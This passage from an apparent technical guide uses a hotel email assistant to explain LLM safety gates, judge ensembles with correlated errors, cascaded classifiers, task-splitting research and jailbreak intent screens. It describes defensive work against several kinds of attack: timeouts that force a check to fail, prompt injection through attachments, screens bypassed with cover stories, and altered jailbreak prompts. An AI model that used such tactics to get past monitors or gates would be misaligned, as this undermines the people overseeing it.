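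if a required field is empty:                ASK THE GUEST
if record disagrees with the database:       SEND TO STAFF

verdict = judge(message, record), time limit 10 seconds
if verdict is exactly "pass":                RUN THE ANSWERING STEP
if verdict is exactly "stop":                ABORT
otherwise:                                   SEND TO STAFF
```

Each outcome in capitals ends the check. The answering step runs only if the record passes everything and the judge returns one particular word. Code should compare the whole verdict with that word rather than search the verdict for it, since "this should not pass" also contains "pass".

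The program may ask the judge again only when the format of its answer is wrong, not when the answer is "stop". Suppose a judge misses 20% of attacks, and the program asks up to three times and proceeds as soon as it gets a pass. If the verdicts vary independently, 49% of attacks get through (1 − 0.8³). Verdicts do vary in practice. When Yang had three models judge about 100 actions again, one at a time instead of in batches, between 10% and 16% of the verdicts changed.

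When the program aborts, the guest should still get a fixed message with instructions for reaching reception. Otherwise, she may lose the room if the program refused her email by mistake. The message shouldn't include her email or the name of the check that failed, because an attacker could use that information to adjust the next attempt.

Sending a case to staff protects the hotel only if staff have time to review it properly. One of Yang's four judges, recorded as GPT-5.5, often escalated cases to human review. If every review counts as a catch, it missed 1.4% of dangerous actions, by far the best result of the four. If reviews don't count, it missed 9.8%, not far below the 10.9% of the next-best judge, Claude Opus. A hotel whose night clerk approves everything in the queue should plan for the 9.8% rate.

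### When a gate gives no verdict

A gate can time out, return text that the program can't read, or fail to answer. The program should then stop the automatic process and, in the hotel's case, pass the email to staff. Engineers call this failing closed. The answering step is allowed to change bookings only because an earlier check has approved the record, so it shouldn't run if that check didn't finish.

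An attacker may also be able to make the check fail, for example with a very long attachment that pushes a judge past its time limit. If the program treated a timeout as a pass, the attacker could get past the check without fooling the judge.

Failures can also cluster on the messages that most need checking. When Yang tested Claude Haiku on risky code, the provider's safety filter stopped every response in four batches, leaving 40 cases without a verdict. A program that let cases through when the judge gave no answer would have passed all 40.

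Even with constrained decoding, a model can refuse a request that it considers unsafe, or its reply can end before it is complete, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*. OpenAI's software marks both cases, but the developer's program has to check for them.

Failing closed normally adds little work for staff because unreadable verdicts are rare. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports that fewer than 0.1% of the verdicts from nine models were unreadable. At that rate, a judge would return fewer than 10 unreadable verdicts per 10,000 emails. Kohli gave those cases an arbitrary label, which is harmless in a study of averages, but a gate that did the same would let some emails through unchecked. During an outage at the model's provider, staff would have to handle all the mail. The hotel can tolerate slow replies, but a service where delay is dangerous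 would need a backup judge.

### Several gates in a row

Developers often put several gates in a row and let any of them stop a message. Suppose each of k gates stops a share f of harmless messages and misses a share m of attacks, and the gates err independently. A harmless message then passes every gate with probability (1 − f)ᵏ, so the gates together refuse 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ of harmless messages. The probability that an attack gets through is mᵏ.

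Suppose the hotel receives 10,000 messages, of which 20 contain an injection, and each gate refuses 1% of harmless messages and misses 20% of attacks. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general:

| Gates | Attacks that pass | Harmless messages stopped | Attacks among stopped messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4 | 100 | 14% |
| Two, independent | 0.8 | 199 | 9% |
| Three, independent | 0.16 | 296 | 6% |
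| Three, identical errors | 4 | 100 | 14% |

With three independent gates, about one attack gets through in every six batches of 10,000 messages. But staff have to read about 316 stopped messages per batch to find 20 attacks, and people who find so few may stop looking carefully. Each added gate also stops more harmless messages for every additional attack it catches. The first stops about 6 per attack, while the third stops about 98 more harmless messages and catches only 0.64 more attacks, or about 150 per attack.

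If all three gates make exactly the same errors, the second and third do nothing except add cost. Real gates fall somewhere between these two cases. For two gates with the same miss rate, the chance that both miss an attack is

m² + φ × m × (1 − m)

where φ is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. With m at 20% and φ at 0.43, both gates miss 10.9% of attacks, where independent gates would miss 4%. About 2.2 of the 20 attacks would then get through two gates instead of 0.8.

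### Errors that models share

The value of 0.43 is the approximate correlation between the errors of two real judges. Yang found that each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions and that both missed the same action 5.2% of the time, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent.

Models often make the same mistakes on other tasks too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found 87% agreement among the models that got a question wrong. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

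Researchers often express this overlap as a number of "effective" votes, which is the number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of evidence. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number is k / (1 + (k − 1)φ). Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges from seven model families, which gives 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges with that correlation could not raise the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports about 2.6 effective votes from 21 combinations of model and prompt, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports 3.51 from ten judges.

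These figures are for votes, but how often every judge is wrong at once matters more for gates in a row. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent judges would almost never all fail on the same item. The judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of those 51 "errors" may be reasonable answers. Still, Kohli attributes only a small part of the panel's shortfall to differences in item difficulty.

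Buying the second judge from another company helps less than one might hope. In *SynthAVE*, the average error correlation was 0.53 for judges from the same model family and 0.34 for judges from different families. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company make more similar errors, but so do more accurate models, even when they come from different companies. A hotel that wants two good judges may therefore get two that make similar mistakes, whichever companies it chooses. Yang found no clear benefit from mixing companies once the records showed reliably which models had answered.

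A judge and a set of rules make a better pair. Yang's rules missed 13.4% of dangerous actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, both would miss 1.4% of these actions, close to the measured 1.3%. Adding the rules to a panel of three judges also helped more than adding a fourth judge. Across the four possible panels, the rules caught 86 actions that the panel had let through and a fourth judge caught 22, not counting requests for human review.

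Yang says this doesn't prove independence. On a set of risky commands from another research team, all the gates missed most cases, and the rules and judges overlapped considerably more. Rules that miss half of all attacks also add limited protection, however unusual their mistakes. Nobody was trying to beat the gates in these tests, and an attacker who knows about both the rules and the judges could write one message to get past both. Miss rates from any fixed test would then mean little.

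### A cheap check before a costly one

Sending every message through every gate is expensive. The program can instead run a cheap check on every message and an expensive one only on those the cheap check flags. If the cheap check costs c₁ per message, the expensive one costs c₂, and the cheap check flags a share p of messages, the average cost per message is c₁ + p × c₂.

Unlike with gates in a row, the program now refuses a harmless message only if both checks flag it, and an attack gets through if either check misses it. The first check, which uses less compute, should therefore flag messages even on weak suspicion. Suppose it flags 10% of the hotel's harmless messages and misses 2% of attacks, while the second check has the same error rates as the gates above. If their errors are independent, the second check reads about 1,020 messages instead of 10,000, and false refusals fall from 100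 to 10. The number of attacks that get through rises only from 4 to 4.3. In practice, false refusals would fall by less, since the two checks often flag the same harmless messages.

Anthropic has measured the effect on real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The defence uses classifiers, which here are models trained to label text as harmful or harmless. In one version, a small classifier read every exchange and sent about 10% of them to a classifier roughly three times as large. By the formula, this takes 1/3 + 0.10, or about 43%, of the compute needed to run the large classifier on every exchange.

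The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. This is a simple calculation on numbers that the main model already produces while it writes, so it costs almost nothing. During a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. By the formula, that should cost about an eighth as much as the earlier version, and Cunningham and colleagues report a saving of about that size:

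| System | Computing cost (older system = 100%) | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older system, with separate checks on input and output | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

In a background test that recorded refusals without imposing them, the system would have refused only about one in 110 of the exchanges that the probe flagged. Relying on the probe alone would have meant refusing all of them.

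Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the 0.05% with a rate of 0.38% for its original classifiers, an 87% drop. The improvement looks smaller in the table, where the older system that Cunningham and colleagues tested refused only 0.073% and the version with a small classifier refused less than the final one. The reduction in computing is clearer, since Anthropic puts the added computing at about 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, compared with 23.7% for the original classifiers.

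The second stage combines the probe's score with the classifier's. Cunningham and colleagues found that these two err more independently than two ordinary classifiers do, much as Yang found for rules and judges. Paid attackers found one serious weakness in the combined system in about 198,000 attempts. They had found two in the single classifier in 226,000 attempts, but these counts are too small to rank the two systems.

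A hotel that rents its model usually can't attach a probe, because it has no access to the model's internal numbers. Its first stage would be rules and database lookups, perhaps with a small guard model that has a low threshold for flagging. The hotel is also unlikely to refuse as little as 0.05% of its mail, because a hostile request to change a date can look exactly like a real one, whereas requests for help with weapons are rare and usually look quite different from ordinary traffic.

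## Whether splitting a task into steps improves the result

A cascade uses more model calls than a single prompt, and every gate between the calls will sometimes stop an honest guest. The hotel may accept this for security, but many developers split tasks because they expect better answers. Experiments on language models from 2022 to 2024 mostly support this expectation, although the cascades often had advantages besides splitting the task. For newer models that reason before they answer, the best comparison so far found that a single call usually does as well as a cascade or better when both use the same amount of computation.

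### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose the hotel finds that three calls produce better replies to guests than one call does. The model may handle three narrow tasks better than one broad one. But the replies may also have improved because the model wrote out some reasoning first, which it could have done in a single call. *Prompt Chaining in Practice* (2026) distinguishes this technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, from prompt chaining, in which the output of one prompt becomes the input of the next. To find out whether separate calls help, a researcher has to compare them with a single call in which the model reasons through the same steps.

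Three calls also tend to produce more text than one, and models often answer better when they write more before answering. A fair test therefore lets the single call reason for longer, producing up to as much text as the three combined. If the extra computation explains the improvement, a hotel that only wants good replies could let its model reason for longer instead of building a cascade.

Experiments can test whether a cascade beats a plain prompt, whether it beats a single call that reasons, and whether it still does so on an equal budget. Most early experiments address only the first two questions.

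### Early experiments

Wu and colleagues asked 20 people at a software company to rewrite harsh feedback in a friendlier way or make flashcards for a trip to Paris. Everyone worked once with a ready-made chain of prompts and once with an ordinary prompt box, using the same model. Two raters who didn't know which result was which preferred the chained one in 85% and 80% of cases. But participants could edit the text between steps, and those making flashcards often deleted irrelevant topics before the next step. The study therefore measured how well a person and a cascade work together. The hotel might see a similar benefit if a receptionist corrected each record, but an automatic assistant has nobody to do that.

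Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested a method that needs no editing. The model breaks a problem into easier subproblems, then solves them in order, with each prompt including the answers so far. They compared this method with chain-of-thought prompting on a version of GPT-3. In one benchmark, SCAN, the model must translate commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions. On long commands, least-to-most prompting scored 99.7% and chain-of-thought prompting 16.2%, although only the least-to-most prompts included examples of how to break up a command.

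The gain was much smaller on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems:

| Steps needed to solve the problem | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.7% | 74.5% |
| 3 | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| 4 | 59.4% | 59.7% |
| 5 or more | 39.1% | 45.2% |
| All problems | 60.9% | 62.4% |

Planning before solving slightly reduced accuracy on the shortest problems and improved it on the longest. In this test, the model planned and solved each problem in a single call, so the figures don't measure the effect of separate calls. Zhou and colleagues also found that the model could solve almost all the problems it had missed once a person had written the subproblems. Finding the right subproblems is most of the work in a maths problem, whereas it is obvious how to split SCAN's commands.

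*Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) came closest to isolating the effect of separate calls. GPT-3 had to take the letter at a given position in each word of a name and join the letters. In the single-call version, the examples in the prompt spelled out the whole procedure: listing the words, numbering the letters in each, picking the right ones and joining them. The cascade followed the same procedure with a separate prompt for each part. Its accuracy stayed close to 100% as the names got longer, while the single-call version's accuracy fell noticeably.

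This is good evidence that separate calls helped GPT-3, because both versions used the same reasoning. Khot and colleagues think a model learns a difficult subtask better from a separate prompt, partly because that prompt can hold more examples of it. But the task was hard only because GPT-3 struggled to find the third letter of a word, which a line of code can do perfectly.

Accuracy in maths improved for a different reason. The original program looked for the words "answer is" and took the number that followed, so it missed correct answers that the model had phrased another way. A second call read the answer out of the model's reasoning, without doing any maths, and raised accuracy from 36% to 50.6% on GSM8K and from 78% to 95% on an easier set of problems. A developer today could get much the same benefit by asking for the answer in a fixed field.

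Khot and colleagues also tested questions that need facts from several documents. The cascade answered one part of the question, used the answer to search for the next document, and so on. The ordinary method searched once, using the whole question. With the two main models and three datasets, the cascade did better in every case except one, where the methods were about equal. A single call without a search tool can't do this, however long it reasons, because the next search depends on the answer to the first part.

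### Drafting, criticising and revising

In *Prompt Chaining or Stepwise Prompt?*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 draft a summary of a news article, criticise the draft and then revise it, either in three calls or in a single call that listed all three stages. A GPT-4 judge compared each result with a summary that GPT-4 had written without criticising or revising it. Across 100 articles, the three-call summaries won 77 times and lost 9 times, while the single-call summaries won 53 times and lost 18 times.

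Sun and colleagues suggest that a model that has to draft and revise in the same call writes a poor draft on purpose, so that it has something to fix. Their figures fit this for GPT-3.5 and the open model Mixtral, whose drafts were slightly worse when the revision was part of the same call. The figures don't fit it for GPT-4, whose single-call drafts beat the ordinary summaries 34 times and lost 26 times.

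Length could explain some of the difference. The three-call summaries averaged 174 words, the single-call ones 146 and the ordinary ones 113, and model judges tend to rate longer texts higher. On irrelevant material, though, the judge rated the three-call summaries worse than the ordinary ones 42 times and better 19 times. Two postgraduate students also compared 30 pairs of GPT-4 summaries. They preferred the three-call version 14 times and the single-call version 8 times, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

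This weakly supports adding a step that reviews each of the hotel's draft replies before it goes out. The review should probably have its own call, but the hotel would need to check that it makes replies more accurate and not just longer.

### Finding the right way to split a task

Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) obtained some of the largest gains in *Iterated Decomposition*. They worked at Ought, the developer of the research assistant Elicit, and wanted Elicit to answer questions about scientific papers. Elicit already used a small cascade, in which one model picked the most relevant paragraph and another answered from it. The team repeatedly looked for the step that caused the most errors, improved it and tested again.

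Improving the cascade raised accuracy at describing the placebo in a medical trial from 25% to 65%, and accuracy on questions about papers in language processing from 38% to 69%. For the placebo task, the researchers also put the paper into a single prompt. This scored 30%, slightly more than the original cascade but less than half as much as the final one. Splitting this task didn't help until they found a good way to split it. The placebo test contained only 20 descriptions, so its figures are rough.

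They also tried several changes on a harder question, how well patients had kept to their treatment:

| Version of the cascade | Correct answers (of 135) |
|---|---|
| Pick one paragraph, then answer | 53% |
| Better method of picking paragraphs | 61% |
| Better picking, plus a step that removes unneeded paragraphs | 54% |
| Better picking, plus a step that adds missing context to paragraphs | 54% |
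| Better picking, plus worked examples in the answering prompt | 70% |

Two of the extra steps reversed most of the earlier gain. The drop from 61% to 54% is only about nine answers, so some of it may be chance, but the steps didn't help here. The biggest improvement came from adding examples to an existing prompt, which a developer could also do with a single call.

A developer can still find such problems more easily in a cascade, because it records what each step received and produced. If the hotel's assistant moves a booking to the wrong day, staff can see whether the parsing step misread the date or the answering step ignored it.

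### Models that reason before they answer

Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. Developers can often limit how many tokens a model uses for this reasoning, so a cascade and a single call can be compared on equal terms. Tran and Kiela (2026) made this comparison in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* with four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

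The questions came from two benchmarks, FRAMES and MuSiQue, and required linking several facts, such as finding the country where the director of a certain film was born. One arrangement gave a single call the whole thinking budget. In the sequential cascade, a planner broke the question into steps, a series of calls worked through them with equal shares of the budget, and a final call combined the results. Tran and Kiela also tested four other arrangements, including a debate in which two copies of the model answered separately and criticised each other before a final call chose an answer.

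Averaged over the models and both benchmarks, the accuracies were:

| Thinking budget (tokens) | Single call | Sequential cascade | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

A budget of 100 tokens was too small for the models to reason usefully in either arrangement. At every larger budget, the single call scored 1 to 4 percentage points higher on average than the sequential cascade. Tran and Kiela conclude that above 100 tokens the single call was either the best system or statistically tied with the best.

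Some models were exceptions. On MuSiQue, with a 5,000-token budget, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.0% with debate and 41.9% with an ordinary single call. The averages also don't prove that a cascade is a bad use of a large budget, since debate had nearly caught up with the single call by 5,000 tokens. But the hotel's planned cascade is much more like the sequential version, which did not catch up.

The budgets were upper limits, so the systems did not always use the same number of tokens. This mostly favoured the cascades. On MuSiQue with a limit of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about twice as much visible reasoning in the sequential cascade as in a single call, but the cascade still scored only 28.7%, compared with 33.1% for the single call.

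Better models may not make splitting a task more useful. Tran and Kiela tested several generations of Gemini on MuSiQue with no limit on thinking. Newer versions generally did better both with a single call and with the task split up, but the single call usually stayed slightly ahead. They cite other research in which cascades and teams of agents helped weaker models more than stronger ones. The models on sale in late 2026 are stronger than most of those tested, so the experiment would have to be repeated to confirm that the pattern holds for them.

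The questions had short factual answers, and the systems had no tools. Tran and Kiela explicitly exclude tasks that involve tools or safety constraints. The hotel's assistant has both, so their results are not evidence against a cascade that looks up a booking between two model calls.

### Working out the request before answering it

None of these experiments tests the hotel's design, in which one step describes the guest's request and another answers it. Tran and Kiela tested something similar inside a single call by telling the model to identify any ambiguities in the question, propose interpretations, choose one and then answer.

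The results were mixed. On MuSiQue with a budget of 2,000 tokens, the extra instruction raised accuracy from 33.4% to 36.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 41.2% to 44.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but lowered it from 27.1% to 23.9% for Qwen3-30B. On FRAMES with the same budget, both Gemini models did about two points worse with the instruction.

Tran and Kiela added the instruction to make the Gemini models think for longer, and they attribute its benefits to the extra thinking. Benchmark questions are also less ambiguous than real emails, so the test provides little evidence about whether a parsing step would help or hurt the hotel's replies.

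The hotel could test this on a few hundred of its old emails. It would compare a plain single call, a single call that states the guest's intent before answering, and a cascade that parses the email in one call and answers it in another, all with the same token limit. Staff would score whether each version made the right change to the right booking. If the single call that states the intent did as well as the cascade, any benefit over the plain call would come from stating the intent first, and the hotel would not need a second call.

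### Details that get lost between steps

Tran and Kiela explain the single call's advantage with a result from information theory. Let C be everything the first step has read, M the message it passes on, and Y the correct answer. If the later step sees only M, then:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. The message M can't reveal more about the correct answer than C, the material it came from, because anyone who has C could write M themselves and then do whatever the later step would have done. They can therefore always do at least as well as someone who has only M.

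Suppose a guest writes that her new flight lands at half past midnight on 14 June. The parsing step correctly enters 14 June as her arrival date. But she needs a bed for the night of 13 June, and the answering step, which receives only the date, will probably give that night to someone else. A model that had read her email would have a good chance of avoiding this mistake.

In principle, the answering step loses nothing if it receives the original request as well as the record, as in the factor p(A | R, Q) from the formula for cascades. The hotel withholds the attachment because it may contain hostile text. This protects the booking system but also removes details that would have improved the reply. The hotel can recover some of them by adding fields with fixed formats, such as an arrival time, but it has to think of each field in advance.

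The inequality applies to the best possible use of the material, but real models often overlook things in long or messy text. Tran and Kiela tested this by damaging the input to Qwen3-30B. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single call still did better than the sequential cascade, but at 70% the cascade did clearly better. When they instead added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, the single call still did better, but by a smaller margin. A guest's rambling email is more like text with irrelevant sentences added than text with most of its words replaced.

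The losses between steps also show up in individual answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 124 of 1,175 MuSiQue questions correctly in a single call but not in the sequential cascade. In 23 of those, the cascade's reasoning contained the correct answer but its final answer did not. The single call had a similar problem in 9 of the 72 questions that only the cascade got right, reaching the correct answer in its reasoning and then giving a different one.

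In Reppert and colleagues' work, many errors began in the first step. The original cascade wrongly reported 51 times that a paper didn't mention how well patients had kept to their treatment, and each time the first step had picked a paragraph without that information. When the researchers supplied the right passages, accuracy rose from 53% to 77%, which removed about half of the errors. The answering step made the remaining errors, which a better first step could not have fixed.

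### Early mistakes that later steps accept

A later step can also receive a wrong record with nothing to indicate the error. Elicit's original cascade failed to describe the placebo in 15 trials. In 14 of them, it had already classified the trial as having no placebo, so it skipped the description.

The hotel's cascade could fail in the same way. If a guest asks what it would cost to cancel and the parsing step records this as a request to cancel, the answering step will cancel the booking and write her a polite confirmation. The database check would let this through, so only a judge that compared the record with her message would catch the mistake. The answering step may even make the mistake harder to spot, because a well-written confirmation suggests that the request was understood.

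Checks can introduce mistakes. To decide whether a trial had a placebo, Reppert and colleagues added steps that identified each group of patients and checked whether any had received one. Another step checked whether the patients could have known which group they were in. Whenever the earlier steps found a likely placebo, this last step found that the patients might have known, and the cascade changed its answer to "unclear". Almost all of the improvement came from a different part of the cascade, which checked the paper paragraph by paragraph.

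### How errors add up

Suppose a cascade has four steps, each right 95% of the time, and the final result is right only if every step is. If the errors are independent, all four are right about 81.5% of the time (0.95⁴). A single call that is right 85% of the time would do better, even though it is less reliable than any one step.

A check between steps can reverse this. Suppose it catches half of the errors and never objects to correct output, and the program then runs the step once more. If p is the step's accuracy, d the share of errors that the check catches and r the accuracy of the retry, the step's new accuracy is:

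p + (1 − p) × d × r

With p and r at 95% and d at 50%, each step is now right 97.4% of the time and all four are right 89.9% of the time, so the cascade beats the single call. The result depends on the assumptions about the check and the retry:

| Four-step cascade | One step right | All four right |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 95.0% | 81.5% |
| Check catches half the errors, retry right 95% of the time | 97.4% | 89.9% |
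| Same, but the check also rejects 10% of correct outputs | 96.9% | 88.2% |
| Check catches half the errors, retry right 50% of the time | 96.3% | 85.8% |

The last row is probably more realistic than the second. If a model misreads an email because the email is confusing, it may well make the same mistake again. A retry is more likely to succeed if the program changes something, such as telling the model what the check found or using a different model.

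The errors of different steps may also be related. If the parsing and answering steps both struggle with the same confusing emails, their mistakes affect fewer emails overall. Without a check, the four-step cascade could be fully right on as few as 80% of emails, if no two steps ever failed on the same email, or as many as 95%, if the steps always failed together.

These calculations also keep every step at 95% after the split, although developers split tasks in the hope that narrower steps will be easier. To match a single call that is right 90% of the time, each of four unchecked steps would have to be right 97.4% of the time. The hotel's cascade mostly needs only two model calls, one to parse the email and one to act on it, because ordinary code handles the permissions and the database. If the code makes no mistakes, each call needs to be right only about 95% of the time to reach the same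 90% without any retries. Replacing a model call with code therefore saves the hotel the cost of the call and removes a source of error.

### A million steps without an error

With enough correction, a cascade can be extremely long. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models that tried to write out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and almost always failed with more.

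Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering, for each move. Each prompt contained a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, and the program passed both to the next call.

The program asked for each move several times and accepted an answer once it was k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p, and all its wrong answers are the same, the correct answer wins the vote with probability:

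pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

Suppose p is 99.9%, roughly the model's rate when its responses were short. Without voting, the chance of making a million moves without an error is practically zero. If the winning answer must lead by two votes, the chance is about 35%, and if it must lead by three, about 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three, and the system solved the whole puzzle without a mistake.

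Voting works only if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake. In a trial of 10,000 randomly chosen moves, the model never got the same move wrong in two separate runs. But during the full solution, a few moves were much harder than the rest, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Repeated errors were more common when the program accepted very long responses or tried to repair badly formatted ones, so the system discarded any response that was malformed or longer than 750 tokens and asked again.

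This matters for the hotel's gate, which sends a badly formatted record back to the parsing step with a note about the error. The bad format may be a sign that the model misunderstood the email, in which case correcting the format would hide the misunderstanding. It may be safer for the program to discard the record and parse the email again.

The hotel could use voting as well. If each of four steps is right 95% of the time, requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes would make all four right 98.9% of the time and take about 2.2 calls per step. But code has to be able to tell when two answers match. It can check whether two records contain the same intent and date, but two good replies to a guest will almost never be identical. The errors also have to vary from one call to the next. If the model usually mistakes the question "Can I leave on Sunday?" for a request to change the booking,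 more votes will make that wrong reading more likely to win.

The puzzle also suits this method unusually well in other ways. Each step has one correct move, and the prompt already contained the strategy. The program can discard all of the history except the current position of the disks and the previous move, because the next step needs nothing else from it. Few emails can be reduced to a short record without losing information that a later step needs.

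### Tasks that gain from splitting

Splitting a task helps most when the relevant information is scattered through more text than a single call can use well. Reppert and colleagues raised accuracy from 71% to 98% at deciding whether a trial had a placebo, mainly by asking about each paragraph separately and combining the answers. Newer models handle long documents better, so the advantage may have shrunk. Ordinary code is also worth trying before a more elaborate system. A search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" got 94% of these decisions right, although it correctly described the placebo only 10% of the time.

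Splitting also makes sense when something useful can happen between calls, such as a search, a database lookup or a correction by a person. It can also help with long jobs made of small steps, if each step has a clear right answer and needs little information from earlier ones. Some writing tasks divide naturally. *Prompt Chaining in Practice* describes a system that produces digests by grouping material by theme, summarising each group and combining the summaries. The hotel could do the same with a month of guest reviews.

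Splitting a short task helps little and may hurt, because there are few intermediate results to track and each extra call can introduce an error. The same is true of questions that require a model to consider many connected facts together, at least if the model reasons well and the text is readable. Splitting is also unlikely to help much when the hardest part is understanding what someone wants, because the first step must still do all of that work and the later steps depend on its result.

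Most of the hotel's emails are short, and a request to change a date involves only a few decisions. A good reasoning model given the booking record could probably handle many of these emails in one call, so a cascade probably wouldn't improve the hotel's replies much. The better reasons to build one are that code can check the booking before anything changes, and that the step that reads a stranger's attachment can be separate from the step that can take actions.

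## Judging a request by its intent before answering

A cascade can also use its first step to decide whether to answer at all. While the hotel's gates check whether the record of a request is correct, an intent screen checks whether the user's own request is acceptable, which usually means whether answering would break the model's content rules. Researchers designed these screens to stop jailbreaks, which often hide a forbidden request inside a story or a role-play, so a screen tries to identify what the user wants.

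### A second model that approves each prompt

Users got past ChatGPT's safety rules on the day OpenAI released it. *Using GPT-Eliezer against ChatGPT Jailbreaking*, a December 2022 post by Aligned AI's founders, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, proposed using a separate language model to check each prompt first. Their instructions told this model to act as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his pessimism about AI safety, and stated that hackers had written some of the prompts. The model had to answer yes or no to sending the prompt to a superintelligent chatbot, then explain its decision. The program would pass the prompt to ChatGPT if the answer was yes and show the user an error message if it was no.

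The post describes informal tests on nine prompts, with ChatGPT itself as the screening model. ChatGPT rejected seven, including a request for a poem about the best way to break into a house. It approved a question about the time in a city and a role-play from which the founders had removed every hint of bad intent. The founders gave a 95% chance that someone would break this exact approach within a week, but a 70% chance that variants would still be useful for AI systems short of superintelligence.

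Several commenters got harmful prompts past the screen. Some approved prompts produced nothing dangerous when other people gave them to ChatGPT, so an attacker sometimes had to get past both models. But the screening model reads the attacker's text in the same prompt as its own instructions, so it is also vulnerable to prompt injection. Armstrong and Gorman suggested screening the screening model, but that extra screen would have the same weakness. In a later note, they compared the successful attacks to SQL injection, as Willison had, and hoped that retraining could make a model treat the user's text strictly as something to assess.

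The screen also rejected harmless prompts. It refused all four that one commenter tried, including a request for ideas for a ten-year-old's birthday. Another commenter pointed out that the real Yudkowsky would probably advise against sending anything to a superintelligence, so the refusals might match his views even though the prompts were harmless. A third replaced him with "an AI researcher" and dropped the request for an explanation. That version accepted all the harmless prompts the commenter tried and still rejected the malicious ones from the post. A hotel that writes such a screen should therefore describe the actual service, an assistant that handles bookings, rather than an imagined catastrophe.

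Commenters also pointed out that the model wrote yes or no before any reasoning, so its explanation could only justify a choice it had already made. Armstrong and Gorman agreed that the reasoning should come first. One commenter suggested ignoring the explanation and comparing the probability of the first word with a threshold, which the developer could adjust to make the screen more or less cautious. *SelfGrader* (2026) describes a screen of this kind, which calculates a safety score from the numbers a model assigns to a few chosen tokens.

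### Reasoning first, then voting

*Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) corrected the order by having the screening model reason step by step about whether a prompt is dangerous or a jailbreak attempt before answering yes or no. The program asks the model several times, adds 2 points for each vote to block the prompt, subtracts 1 for each vote to allow it, and blocks the prompt if the total is positive. Two votes out of five are therefore enough to block a prompt.

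Suppose a single vote misses 20% of attacks and blocks 5% of harmless prompts. If the votes were independent, blocking a prompt when at least two of five votes flag it would miss only 0.7% of attacks and block 2.3% of harmless prompts. But votes from the same model on the same prompt are unlikely to be independent, since a cover story that convinces the model once may well convince it all five times.

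Armstrong and colleagues tested the screen on an attack that sends many randomly altered copies of a forbidden request until one works. They used 1,045 altered prompts that had already succeeded against leading models of 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked all of them with five votes, and the much smaller Llama-3-8B did the same with 25. Llama-3-8B also blocked 99.8% of a sample of 1,000 prompts that had jailbroken it, so the same model could flag a dangerous request as a judge and still comply with it as an assistant.

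In the screen, Claude blocked none of 250 ordinary, harmless prompts and Llama blocked one, a request for dating advice. This is far better than the 2022 version, although a true blocking rate of about 1% could also produce zero blocks in 250 prompts.

These results are weaker evidence about attackers who know about the screen, because the altered prompts were made to fool only the answering model. Armstrong and colleagues argue that fooling both models is difficult, since the answering model has to understand the prompt, and a prompt it can understand is also easier to judge. This is plausible for scrambled text but less so for a well-written cover story. Llama-3-8B missed 2 of 159 unaltered harmful requests, perhaps because alterations look suspicious and these requests had none.

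### Stating the intention before answering

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*, use the same model for both jobs. In the first call, the model states the "essential intention" of the request, with a focus on safety, ethics and legality, and does not answer it. In the second, it answers with that statement in view. If S is the developer's standing instructions, U the user's request, and I₁ and I₂ the instructions for the two calls, then:

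R₁ = LLM(S, I₁ + U)

R₂ = LLM(S, I₁ + U, R₁, I₂)

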